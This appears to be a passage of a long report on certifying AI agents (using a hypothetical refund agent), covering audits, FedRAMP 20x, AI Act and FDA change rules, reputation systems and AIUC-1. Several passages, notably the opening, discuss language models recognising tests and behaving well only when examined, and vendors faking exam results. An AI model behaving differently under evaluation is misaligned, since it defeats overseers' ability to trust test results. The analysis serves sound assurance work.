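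The analogy is weaker here because language models differ from conventional software in how they come to recognise tests. Conventional software can normally detect a test only if a programmer has written code for that purpose. Volkswagen's software could recognise only tests that matched its stored profiles, and investigators could find those profiles in the code. Contag and colleagues built a program that searched 926 versions of the engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and may recognise tests written after it was trained. It also has no list of profiles for investigators to find, and the probes that Donnelly and colleagues tried could not reliably detect when a model had recognised a test.

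### Yearly audits of payment security

A shop that takes card payments has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The standard's 12 main requirements include encrypting card numbers, restricting access to them and testing the network for weaknesses. Every year, larger companies hire an approved assessor, who checks whether they meet the requirements and writes a report. The company is supposed to keep every control in place between assessments.

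Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security assessments, has tracked how many companies still meet payment security requirements between yearly assessments. Its *2024 Payment Security Report* uses interim assessments, done some months before the formal one. Nearly all the companies had passed an earlier yearly assessment.

| Year | Companies with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
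|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In most of these years, fewer than half the companies still met the standard for which they were last certified. An earlier Verizon report found that 80% failed the interim check, according to the trade magazine Digital Transactions. That report also noted that a pass proves compliance only at the time of the assessment, and only for the sites and systems the assessor sampled.

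The sample is small and not random. The latest figures come from six assessment firms, including Verizon, which does not claim that they represent all companies. The published percentages imply a sample of about 63 companies in 2023, nine of them fully compliant, and about 34 in 2022. Even if the 63 had been chosen at random, the true share of fully compliant companies in 2023 could be anywhere from roughly 8% to 25%. Verizon considers some of the 2021 results unreliable because the pandemic reduced the number of reports, and it suggests that preparing for a new version of the standard distracted companies in 2023. There may be no better figures, however. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the standard, neither enforces it nor sees the survey results, according to its *Council CTO on Verizon’s 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018).

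The two columns of the table give very different impressions of the same companies. In 2023, the average company was missing only 4.5% of its controls, but a single missing control was enough to lose full compliance. The standard then had 252 detailed requirements. If each had been missing independently with probability 4.5%, the chance of having them all in place would have been

0.955²⁵² ≈ 0.00001

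or about one in 100,000. The actual share was one in seven, so the lapses must have been concentrated in some companies while others kept everything in order.

A credential that bundles many claims about an agent would become outdated in a similar way. If it makes 12 independent claims, and each has a 90% chance of still being true after six months, the chance that all 12 are still true is 28%. The shop would do better with a separate result and date for each claim. Otherwise, one lapse could make the whole credential useless or, worse, go unnoticed among the 11 claims that still hold.

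Companies were worst at keeping up with the requirement to test their own security regularly. Only 47.6% fully met it at the 2023 interim check, and the largest single gap was in the required quarterly vulnerability scans. If an issuer leaves periodic re-testing to vendors, some will probably stop doing it.

Verizon thinks some companies attend to their controls only as the yearly assessment approaches. It compares this with the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to work differently when they know someone is observing them. An agent might similarly behave well only for a test, but the companies' lapses are easier to prevent. Restoring controls before each audit costs money, so frequent or unannounced audits make it cheaper to leave them in place. An agent can switch between two ways of behaving without any such expense, however often it is tested.

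### Automated checks in FedRAMP 20x

The US programme FedRAMP certifies cloud services for use by federal agencies. Under its older process, a provider wrote long descriptions of its security measures, and an assessor checked them at set times. By 2025, final approval was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years, according to FedRAMP (2025).

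The programme's replacement, FedRAMP 20x, depends on *Key Security Indicators*, which are outcomes that a secure service should be able to demonstrate. The provider writes software that repeatedly checks its own systems against them. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* contains the rules from the pilot stage:

- The provider must check anything a machine can inspect at least every seven days, or every three days for some services, and everything else at least every three months.
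- It must treat a failed check, or a failure of the checking process, as a security weakness and respond to it.
- An independent assessor examines whether the checks are complete and work properly. The assessor may not rely on screenshots or other static output, except to judge the process that produced it.
- The assessor reports findings but does not recommend approval or refusal, which FedRAMP decides.

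The assessor's main job is therefore to certify the monitor. Monitoring shortens the time a fault can go unnoticed. If the next check always catches a changed setting, the average delay before detection is three and a half days with weekly checks and six months with a yearly audit.

The first pilot, for low-risk services, ran from April to September 2025. It drew 26 complete submissions, but FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the programme reviewed only 13 of them in that time. The second pilot tested the method on moderate-risk services and received 14 qualifying submissions. According to FedRAMP (2026), participants liked its speed and freedom, but assessors were unsure how deeply to test. Neither account reports whether the certified services had fewer breaches than others.

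Permanent rules replaced the pilot rules in June 2026. On 2 November, the programme announced its first full certification at Class C, which corresponds roughly to the old moderate level. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that it went to the AI company Perplexity. The certificate covers the security of Perplexity's service, not the accuracy of its answers. The new system keeps a yearly audit. From 1 January 2027, an independent assessor must cover every indicator once a year, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). FedRAMP is still developing the process for Class D, the next class up.

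The clearest results so far come from a much simpler repeated test, which also applies to services certified under the older process. In 2025, FedRAMP found that many providers were missing urgent security messages because they had neglected their inboxes. It now sends a test message every quarter. In March 2026, 80% of 635 services replied (FedRAMP, *Testing Readiness*, 2026). In July, when providers could for the first time lose their certificate for not replying, 652 services replied and ten did not (FedRAMP (2026) lists the ten). The threat probably helped, but providers had also had more practice, and FedRAMP had sent several emails to those that had not replied and asked their government customers to contact them.

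This test works well because it is almost identical to the task that matters. A provider that answers the test message has shown that it can receive an urgent one. The nearest equivalent for the refund agent would be to hide test requests among the shop's real ones.

The rest of the design transfers less easily. A program can check in seconds whether a database is encrypted, but somebody has to judge whether a refund was correct. The vendor would also be checking its own product, so an assessor would need to confirm that the monitor covers every refund, that the vendor cannot quietly relabel mistakes as successes, and that the alarm threshold matches the claim in the credential.

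### Re-assessment after a change

The schemes described so far reassess products on a schedule. A regulator can also require a new assessment when the product changes. FedRAMP 20x does this to a small extent, since one of its *Key Security Indicators* (2026) covers testing changes as a provider deploys them. The EU's AI Act and the US rules for medical devices go further and try to define which changes matter.

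The AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to assess them before sale. A *substantial modification* then triggers a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

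Certificates from outside bodies also expire, after at most five years for AI systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, and four years for uses the Act lists separately, such as biometric identification. Both kinds can be renewed after a fresh assessment. These are long terms for software, when a web certificate will last only 47 days from 2029. The Act therefore relies heavily on providers to notice and report their own substantial modifications. Most providers of systems for the listed uses can also assess those systems themselves, without an outside certificate.

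The rules have no record yet because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Ordinary refunds are not among the listed uses, so these duties would probably not apply to the refund agent, but its issuer could still use the idea.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced the same problem with medical software that its makers want to improve after approval. A maker normally needs fresh approval for a significant change. Since a change in the law in December 2022, it can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. FDA guidance asks for three parts:

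- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the results that each must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any change that follows it without applying again. For example, a company whose software looks for fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would state how many fractures the new version must find, and how many false alarms it may raise, on images the developers did not use for training. If the new version falls short, the company cannot release it under the plan. The plan would not cover a version that also looked for tumours.

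It is hard to judge afterwards whether a change was important, so the plan replaces that question with one that a test can answer. It assumes that the maker controls the changes. A company that rents a model from a supplier can't describe in advance how the supplier will change it.

### A monthly model update

Suppose the refund agent's vendor rents its language model from a supplier that updates it every month. Under a strict rule, each update would end the certificate because the laboratory never tested the new model, so the agent would need 12 certificates a year. Under a lenient rule, the certificate would remain valid as long as the agent still handled refunds, but by December the system it described might no longer exist.

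A better rule treats each claim separately, because the same change can affect one claim and leave another intact:

| Change | What should happen to the credential |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Suspend the reliability claim until the new version passes a test agreed in advance. Keep the $100 limit if the payment tool enforces it |
| The shop rewords its refund policy | Re-test the kinds of request that the new wording affects |
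| The vendor adds a web browser | End every limit claim that depended on the agent having no internet access |
| Someone raises the limit in the payment tool | End the $100 limit claim immediately |
| The agent starts cancelling orders | Require a new certificate for the new task |
| The agent's notes on customers build up | Keep the credential, but monitor the results and re-test with the current notes |

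Only the fifth change alters what the agent is for, so it is the only one that should clearly end the whole certificate. The model update matters most for reliability, because a new model may make different mistakes even if it is better on average. If the $100 limit existed only in the agent's instructions, the update would also suspend the claim about that limit, because a new model might follow the instructions less strictly.

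The test for each update needs some care. A good agent that errs once in 1,000 requests has only a 55% chance of passing the fixed exam of 598 requests. If every monthly version is equally good, the chance that all 12 pass at the first attempt is

0.55¹² ≈ 0.0008

or less than one in a thousand. A rule that ended the certificate at the first mistake would therefore punish almost every good vendor within a year. With the betting test, which tolerates occasional failures, 12 updates at about 1,650 requests each would take about 19,800 requests. At ten cents each, that comes to roughly $2,000 a year, which seems affordable for a product that many shops rent.

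The plan should require each version to meet the original limit of one error in 200. Checking only that each version is about as good as the last would take less work, but small declines could then accumulate, as they can when a monitor's baseline keeps moving.

Frequent re-testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck, so the shop should keep an alarm on the agent's live work after every successful re-test.

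The supplier also has to cooperate by keeping the old model available for a few weeks, so that the vendor can continue to use the certified version while the laboratory tests the new one. If the supplier replaces the model overnight, the reliability claim lapses immediately, and employees may have to approve refunds until the test results arrive.

If a supplier doesn't declare a change, no re-assessment takes place, and a credential that depends only on declared changes stays valid. Some suppliers have changed their models without announcing it. An expiry date protects the shop in that case, because a two-month term means an undeclared change could go untested for two months at most. Under the AI Act's maximum terms, it could go untested for years.

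## Evidence on track records and reputations

An agent keeps working between assessments, and every refund it handles is possible evidence of how good it is. A shop that wants to use this evidence needs to know who kept the record and what they could have left out.

### Claimed, signed and complete histories

Suppose the refund agent has handled 50,000 requests and got 500 wrong, an error rate of 1%. If the vendor writes "99.8% accurate" on its website, that is a *claimed history*, and the shop has only the vendor's word for it.

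A *signed history* carries the digital signature of someone who vouches for it, such as the marketplace where the agent works. As with other credentials, the signature rules out later tampering but does not show that the entries are true or that none are missing. The vendor could submit genuine, validly signed entries for the 49,500 correct refunds and only 100 of the errors. The record would then show an error rate of 0.2%, well within the shop's limit of one in 200.

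A *complete history* includes every attempt, so it needs a log that the holder cannot prune. A marketplace could build one like this:

1. The marketplace gives each request the next number in a sequence before the agent sees it.
2. The result goes into the log under that number, with a hash of the previous entry, so that removing or changing an entry breaks the chain.
3. The marketplace regularly publishes the latest hash and the total number of requests.
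4. Anyone who reads the log counts a number without a result as a failure.

Requests have to be numbered before their outcomes are known, because a vendor that could register a request after seeing the outcome would register only its successes. Publishing the hash makes it harder for the marketplace to show different logs to different customers, provided that the customers compare what they see. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Gaurav Mittal recommends a public log of this kind for signed statements about agents. His precedent is Certificate Transparency, in which web certificate authorities publicly list the certificates they issue. This lets outsiders catch dishonest authorities, though it doesn't make authorities honest.

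A complete log can still contain wrong results, for example if nobody noticed an overpayment. It also covers only one identity. A vendor could run ten copies of an agent that fails 1% of the time, each under its own name, and wait until each has handled 300 requests. There is about a 40% chance that at least one copy would have a perfect record, and the vendor could then advertise that copy.

### The market for lemons

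Most agents advertise without a track record. Mittal compared what providers can publish through A2A, a protocol agents use to find each other, and MCP, a protocol they use to find tools. Both let a provider describe how to call a skill, but neither has a field for how often the skill works, what evidence supports that claim or when the claim expires. A good refund agent and a bad one can therefore publish identical advertisements.

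Mittal's argument comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then keep them, so the average quality of the cars for sale falls, and so does the price. Similarly, a shop that cannot tell reliable agents from unreliable ones will pay every vendor the same. A vendor then earns nothing extra for making its agent reliable, so it stops spending money on reliability.

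A credential can prevent this if it costs more to get dishonestly than honestly. Let g be the extra income a vendor gets when shops believe that its agent is reliable. A vendor with a reliable agent pays c_H to get the credential, and a vendor with an unreliable one pays c_H + c, because it also has to fake the result. Faking is unprofitable if the total cost exceeds the gain:

c_H + c > g

The credential must also be worth its cost to an honest vendor, so c_H can be no larger than g. If honest vendors pay almost nothing, the condition becomes c > g, so sustaining a false claim must cost more than it earns.

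Suppose a reputation for reliability is worth $10,000 a year and an honest vendor pays $2,000 for its exams. The exams can separate good vendors from bad only if faking the results costs more than $8,000 on top of the $2,000. A vendor could get an unreliable agent through a year of monthly exams for about $120 by secretly using a stronger model, so exams that allow such help would not meet this condition.

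Economists have three standard remedies for hidden quality, and Mittal adapts each of them to agents:

- *Signalling* means that the provider publishes a claim with evidence. Mittal's example is an agent with a reliability of about 0.91 on a named benchmark, which falls for texts longer than about 8,000 tokens. The claim names the software version and expires after 30 days.
- *Screening* means that the customer sets a task with a known answer, or relies on someone else's signed test.
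- *Reputation* means that customers remember past results, so that a provider caught in a false claim loses future income.

Mittal estimates the future income at stake as roughly

δ/(1 − δ) × p × g

where p is the chance of detection in each period, g is now the gain per period, and δ is how much a vendor values next period's income relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, the first factor is 9. If shops detect a false claim 5% of the time, the expected loss is 0.45g and lying still pays. At 20% it is 1.8g, and lying doesn't pay.

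The paper contains proofs and a small simulation but no measurements of a live system, as Mittal acknowledges. The simulation uses no language model, and Mittal chose the agents' reliabilities (0.55 and 0.92). The simulated market collapses without the remedies and recovers when c exceeds g, but this only illustrates the proofs.

Mittal is mainly concerned with agents that misjudge their own ability, but the proofs assume that each provider knows how good its agent is. A penalty for false claims gives a mistaken provider a reason to test its agent, but it cannot deter false claims that the provider believes. The proofs also require tasks with checkable answers, and the reputation remedy requires lasting identities.

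### Trust seals on websites

Websites offer a large natural test of the lemons argument. In the 2000s, many displayed a privacy seal from an organisation such as TRUSTe or BBBOnLine. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compares these seals with automated tests by the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor gave each site's sign-up form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the software that sites offered and checked it for spyware. The comparison covers about half a million popular sites.

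| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman found the opposite for TRUSTe's seal: 0.17% of trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The difference remained after he controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

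TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' descriptions of themselves. It charged up to $7,999 a year, but honest and dishonest sites faced the same fee, so the fee did not make faking more expensive than honesty. Enforcement did little to change that. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of 3,416 complaints required a member to change anything. TRUSTe also earned money only from the sites it accepted.

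BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, and its members did better. The sample is small, however, so even if its members had been no better than other sites, there was about a 7% chance that three or fewer would have failed. BBBOnLine's checks were also slow, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Edelman's measure of trustworthiness is broader than TRUSTe's rules, which concerned privacy and did not limit how much email a site could send. He also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. These are fair objections to calling TRUSTe's checks worthless by its own standards, but a visitor who took the seal as a general sign of safety would still have been misled.

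The seal's good early record did not protect later users. Edelman traced old membership lists and found that the share of untrustworthy members rose from zero in 1998 to 3.4% in January 2006. The early figures are approximate because he had to judge old members by their behaviour at the time of his study. The rise fits his suggestion that reputable founding members gave the seal a good name, and that worse sites later benefited from it while users were slow to notice.

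### Cheap new identities

A bad reputation deters misconduct only if the culprit has to keep it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed what happens when anyone can start again under a new name. In their model, strangers meet in pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gains 2. If neither does, both get nothing. Everyone can see what each name has done before.

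If players can't change their names, they can deter cheating by cooperating with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. But if they can change names freely, a player can cheat, collect the payoff of 2, and return as a newcomer. Established players can deter this by treating newcomers badly for a while, so that a player loses something by changing names. Friedman and Resnick prove that if players sometimes make mistakes, or a few are malicious, no other arrangement produces much more cooperation.

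For example, shops might pay an unknown refund agent $300 a month less than an established one for its first six months. A vendor that abandoned a bad name would then lose $1,800, so any misconduct that earned less than that would not be worthwhile. An honest new vendor also loses $1,800, which is the social cost in the paper's title.

An entry fee has a similar effect, but it keeps out people who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate provider that gives each person one permanent pseudonym for each community, without revealing who they are. For agents, tying the name to the company that operates them would make more sense, because software can produce new agents without limit. A company could still get new names by setting up subsidiaries, but that takes longer than creating an account.

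### Inflated ratings

Friedman and Resnick assume that the public record of behaviour is accurate, but much of a real reputation comes from customers' ratings, and customers often withhold criticism. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online market for freelance work. Between 2007 and 2016, the average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars, and the share of perfect ratings grew from 33% to 85%.

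Better workers could explain some of the rise, so the researchers looked for measures of satisfaction that might inflate less. They trained a program on early reviews to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later reviews. By this measure, more than half the increase was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

The marketplace also collected private ratings for a time, and these fell while the public ones rose. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% publicly gave that worker four stars or more. When the marketplace began publishing averages of the private ratings, they started to rise too. Workers couldn't easily tell who had rated them poorly, so fear of retaliation is a poor explanation for the rise. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers didn't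 want to harm the workers' prospects. As high ratings become normal, a four-star rating hurts a worker more, and fewer employers are willing to give one.

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that average ratings rose in all five marketplaces they covered. They expect less inflation where raters have no personal contact with whoever they rate, so an AI agent's ratings might inflate more slowly. Few customers will feel sorry for a program that handles refunds, though they may still feel sorry for a small vendor.

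Inflated ratings can still be useful. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) argue in *Learning from Online Ratings* that buyers can learn quickly from biased ratings. If bad sellers still receive fewer high ratings than good ones, a buyer who knows about the bias can allow for it. That becomes harder when 85% of ratings are perfect. A shop would do better to count how often the payment matched the policy, because that count doesn't depend on how generous raters are.

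### Reputation on public agent registries

ERC-8004 is a protocol for listing agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers whose past entries are hard to alter. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. Anyone can register an agent, and any account except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators can post feedback on it. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all registrations and feedback up to 13 May 2026.

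| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
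| Median cost of moving an agent's score across 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. Customers of the same exchange could also share a source, so this does not prove that one person controls the accounts. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to many agents in turn, which looks automated. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment that customers of these agents normally use.

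Manipulation is cheap because the registry's built-in score is a simple average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of perfect 100s needed to raise it to a target τ is

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten perfect ratings to reach 90, which would cost less than three cents on Base. The median agent needs only one. In fact, the registry doesn't limit ratings to 100, so a single extreme value can move any score. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce the most-rated agent from 99.9 to zero, despite its 1,552 existing ratings. Reviewers also use the same field for star ratings, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars, and averaging these together is meaningless.

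Feedback flagged as fake had raised the median Ethereum score by 11 points but lowered the median BNB Smart Chain score by nine. These figures cover only agents that still had some reviews after the flagged feedback was removed.

The blockchain shows which account posted each of these records, and reviewers can mark their feedback as withdrawn but cannot delete it. The log of feedback is therefore complete, but it doesn't include a count of jobs, because nobody has to record a refund that went wrong and most entries have no visible connection to any job. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring each review to refer to a verifiable payment or task, limiting the influence of reviewers with a common funder, and making feedback more expensive when more money depends on it.

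The study covers only the first three and a half months of a young system, and little money was at stake. The median agent with traceable payments on Base had received about $0.70. The protocol's registry of independent checks had not launched on these blockchains. Xiong and colleagues did not try to show that anyone lost money by trusting a false score. The risk will grow if other agents start to spend money automatically based on these scores. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that the reputation system sets no limit on how much such a buyer could lose, and proposes authorising payments according to the trust that honest agents have extended.

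### Service history in safety standards

Seals and ratings fail mostly because of poor record-keeping. A good record can be stronger evidence than any exam that is practical to run, partly because the agent has no exam to recognise and behave differently in. If a shop handles 100 requests a day, fully checks all 36,500 in a year and finds 73 errors, it can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate was below 0.25%, half the rate the shop allows.

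Engineers who certify safety-critical software accept this kind of evidence under certain conditions. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, allows a developer to claim some credit for a program's service history. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has a similar provision for components "proven in use". Both require evidence that the earlier service is relevant to the new one and that someone would have noticed any faults.

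| Condition | What the refund agent's record must show |
|---|---|
| Same version | Which model, instructions and tools handled each request, and what changed between them |
| Similar use | That the earlier customers, refund policies and amounts resemble the new shop's |
| Dependable fault reporting | That the shop would have found wrong refunds, including those that customers had no reason to report |

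The same-version condition is the hardest to meet with a rented model. If the supplier updates the model every month, a year's record is 12 separate records of about 3,000 requests each, and an unannounced update can void a record without anyone knowing. One month may still be enough for a busy shop. With six errors in 3,000 requests, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is just under 0.4%. A shop with 20 requests a day and one error in a month could claim only that its error rate is below about 0.8%, which is too high to meet the shop's own limit. Shops that use the same version could also combine their records.

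Combining records from different shops makes it harder to show that an agent's past use resembles a new customer's, since each shop gets different requests. Even at the same shop, a record of handling refunds under $100 would not justify raising the limit to $1,000, because larger payments could attract more determined fraudsters. The vendor should divide its record by type of request and amount, and cite only the parts that match the new customer's intended use.

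Fault reporting depends on the shop more than on the agent. The shop needs the same full checks of a random sample as it does for live monitoring. It also needs to record failures that an employee corrected before any money moved, because they are still evidence about the agent.

IEC 61508 also requires a component to have a clearly restricted and specified function. A valve controller easily meets this requirement. A refund agent comes closer to meeting it than a general assistant, especially if its payment tool enforces the limit, but its language model accepts any text a customer writes.

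### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo's driverless taxis have one of the best service records of any AI system. According to Waymo, they drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82% lower than the company's estimate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The taxis also had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

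Waymo's record meets several of the conditions for a good history. US law requires operators of driverless cars to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, so Waymo cannot simply omit its worst crashes. The miles driven serve as the number of attempts. Waymo also lists the official reports it used, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. The adjustments for crashes that human drivers never report to the police are less certain.

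An independent analysis also favours Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million miles and found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The institute counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that the data run from 2021 to 2024 and that Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in only one of the four cities, Austin.

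On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua (2026) describes the two incidents behind the ban in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets but continued to serve city streets.

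Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure doesn't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers there, and the ban does not contradict it. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025, and a year later it used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

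The incidents also would not have appeared in a crash record from any road. A car that drives into a construction zone and hits nothing adds miles but no crashes to its record, so the mistake makes it look slightly safer. The department's concern was closer to a limit claim, that the cars do not enter closed roads, and an average of crashes per mile cannot support that claim. A useful record for it would show every closure the cars met, how many they entered, and how often a person had to intervene.

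Waymo's software had also changed during the period the record covers. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction, after which Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway service from late July. The department says the cars kept entering construction zones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the cars and software make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the accumulated miles. He also pointed out that remote staff can help a car in difficulty, so the record reflects the combined performance of the cars and staff.

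Under the service-history conditions, the May correction should have started a new count for construction zones, because the miles driven before it could not show whether it worked. The record of injuries on city streets could have continued. The published total includes only miles driven before freeway service resumed in late July.

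## What current agent certificates test

A new agent has no service history, and a shop choosing between vendors can't wait a year for one to build up. Vendors can instead offer a certificate, such as AIUC-1 from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up that also sells insurance for agents.

Three other schemes are research proposals. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades a single release of an agent on how well it is built and how strong the evidence for that is. Feng and colleagues propose certificates for how independently an agent may act. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a simulated exam that an agent must pass before deployment.

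| | AIUC-1 | AgentStripes | Autonomy certificate | Simulation gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A named agent product | One released version | One combination of model, prompts, tools and environment | One agent version with a stated scope |
| Examiner | AIUC tests the agent, and an outside auditor checks the controls | Language models, with fixed rules for the final level | An outside body | Software that generates scenarios from an industry's rules |
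| Evidence | Policies, records and tests | Documents and code, plus recorded runs for higher levels | Private tests | Simulated tasks |
| Interval | Tests at least every three months, controls yearly | Once per release | At each renewal | Once, before deployment |
| Re-test trigger | The calendar | A new release | A change to the combination | A new version |
| What ends validity | Expiry after 12 months, or a missed round of tests | Nothing, as it issues no certificate | A change without renewal | A change of version |
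| Main claim | Safeguards exist and outsiders have tested them | The release is at least this well engineered | The agent acts no more independently than this | The agent follows the rules in simulation |

### The AIUC-1 requirements

The wording of the AIUC-1 requirements is in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. There are 51 requirements. Most concern the vendor's policies, safeguards and records, such as a plan for dealing with harmful answers or a log of the agent's actions. Six call for outsiders to test the agent itself, at least every three months, for:

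- resistance to attacks, such as hidden instructions in a customer's message
- harmful answers
- answers outside the agent's intended subject
- other risks specific to the product
- invented facts
- use of tools beyond the agent's authority

According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, the certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the quarterly testing continues. In its submission, AIUC calls the yearly review of controls an "annual reassessment".

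Certification usually takes between four and ten weeks. The vendor first chooses the product and sets up an environment for the tests. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, AIUC then helps the vendor fill any gaps in its safeguards before running the tests. An accredited auditor examines the evidence and sends a report to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

AIUC's submission gives an example very close to the refund agent, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The vendor would have to show the settings that restrict the agent's tools, the transaction cap and the tool-call records. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional.

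Auditing and testing provide the right kind of evidence for the $100 limit. The auditor can inspect the limit, and the tester can check whether the agent can get around it by making three payments of $90.

The scheme supports reliability claims much less well, because none of its 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports that its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category if the tests were evenly divided. Passing all 417 tests in a category would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.7%, and only in the situations the testers chose. Many of those situations are attacks, which make up a small share of the requests an ordinary shop receives, so a refund agent could resist every attack and still misread the refund policy for one honest customer in 50.

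AIUC explains in its submission that certification ordinarily indicates that a product conforms to specified criteria, and that a bank still has to find out whether the controls work in its own set-up. Neither certification nor the bank's own check guarantees safety.

### Which version the tests cover

AIUC-1 certifies a specific system but lets the vendor keep changing it. The vendor must decide which changes need formal approval, test those changes internally and record who approved them. The standard's examples of such changes include a new model, a material change to the main instructions, the removal of a safeguard, and any other change that shifts test performance by 10%.

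The last example threshold is very loose for a reliability claim. A refund agent that is right 99.5% of the time could fall to almost 90%, about 20 times the error rate the shop allows, before a change reached that threshold. A vendor can set a stricter threshold, but a shop would have to ask which one the vendor uses.

None of the requirements include a new outside test whenever the agent changes, so the next test may be up to three months away, or about 46 days on average. At 100 requests a day, the agent would handle an average of about 4,600 requests before anyone outside the vendor examined the new version. If the error rate rose from 0.5% to 5%, the agent would make about 200 extra mistakes in that time.

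AIUC's submission recommends a stricter approach for banks, with a targeted reassessment after changes such as a new model version, a new tool, a change in memory, a different customer population or a newly discovered capability. A shop could copy the submission's list of changes into its contract with the vendor.

The shop also needs to know what the vendor submitted. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to include. He advises buyers to look for specific model versions in the report. If the report describes only "the agent", the certificate probably doesn't cover what the buyer will use.

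The requirements also do little to tie the certificate to the running software, since a cryptographic identity for each agent and a checksum for the model are both optional.

### Whether the vendor can recognise the tests

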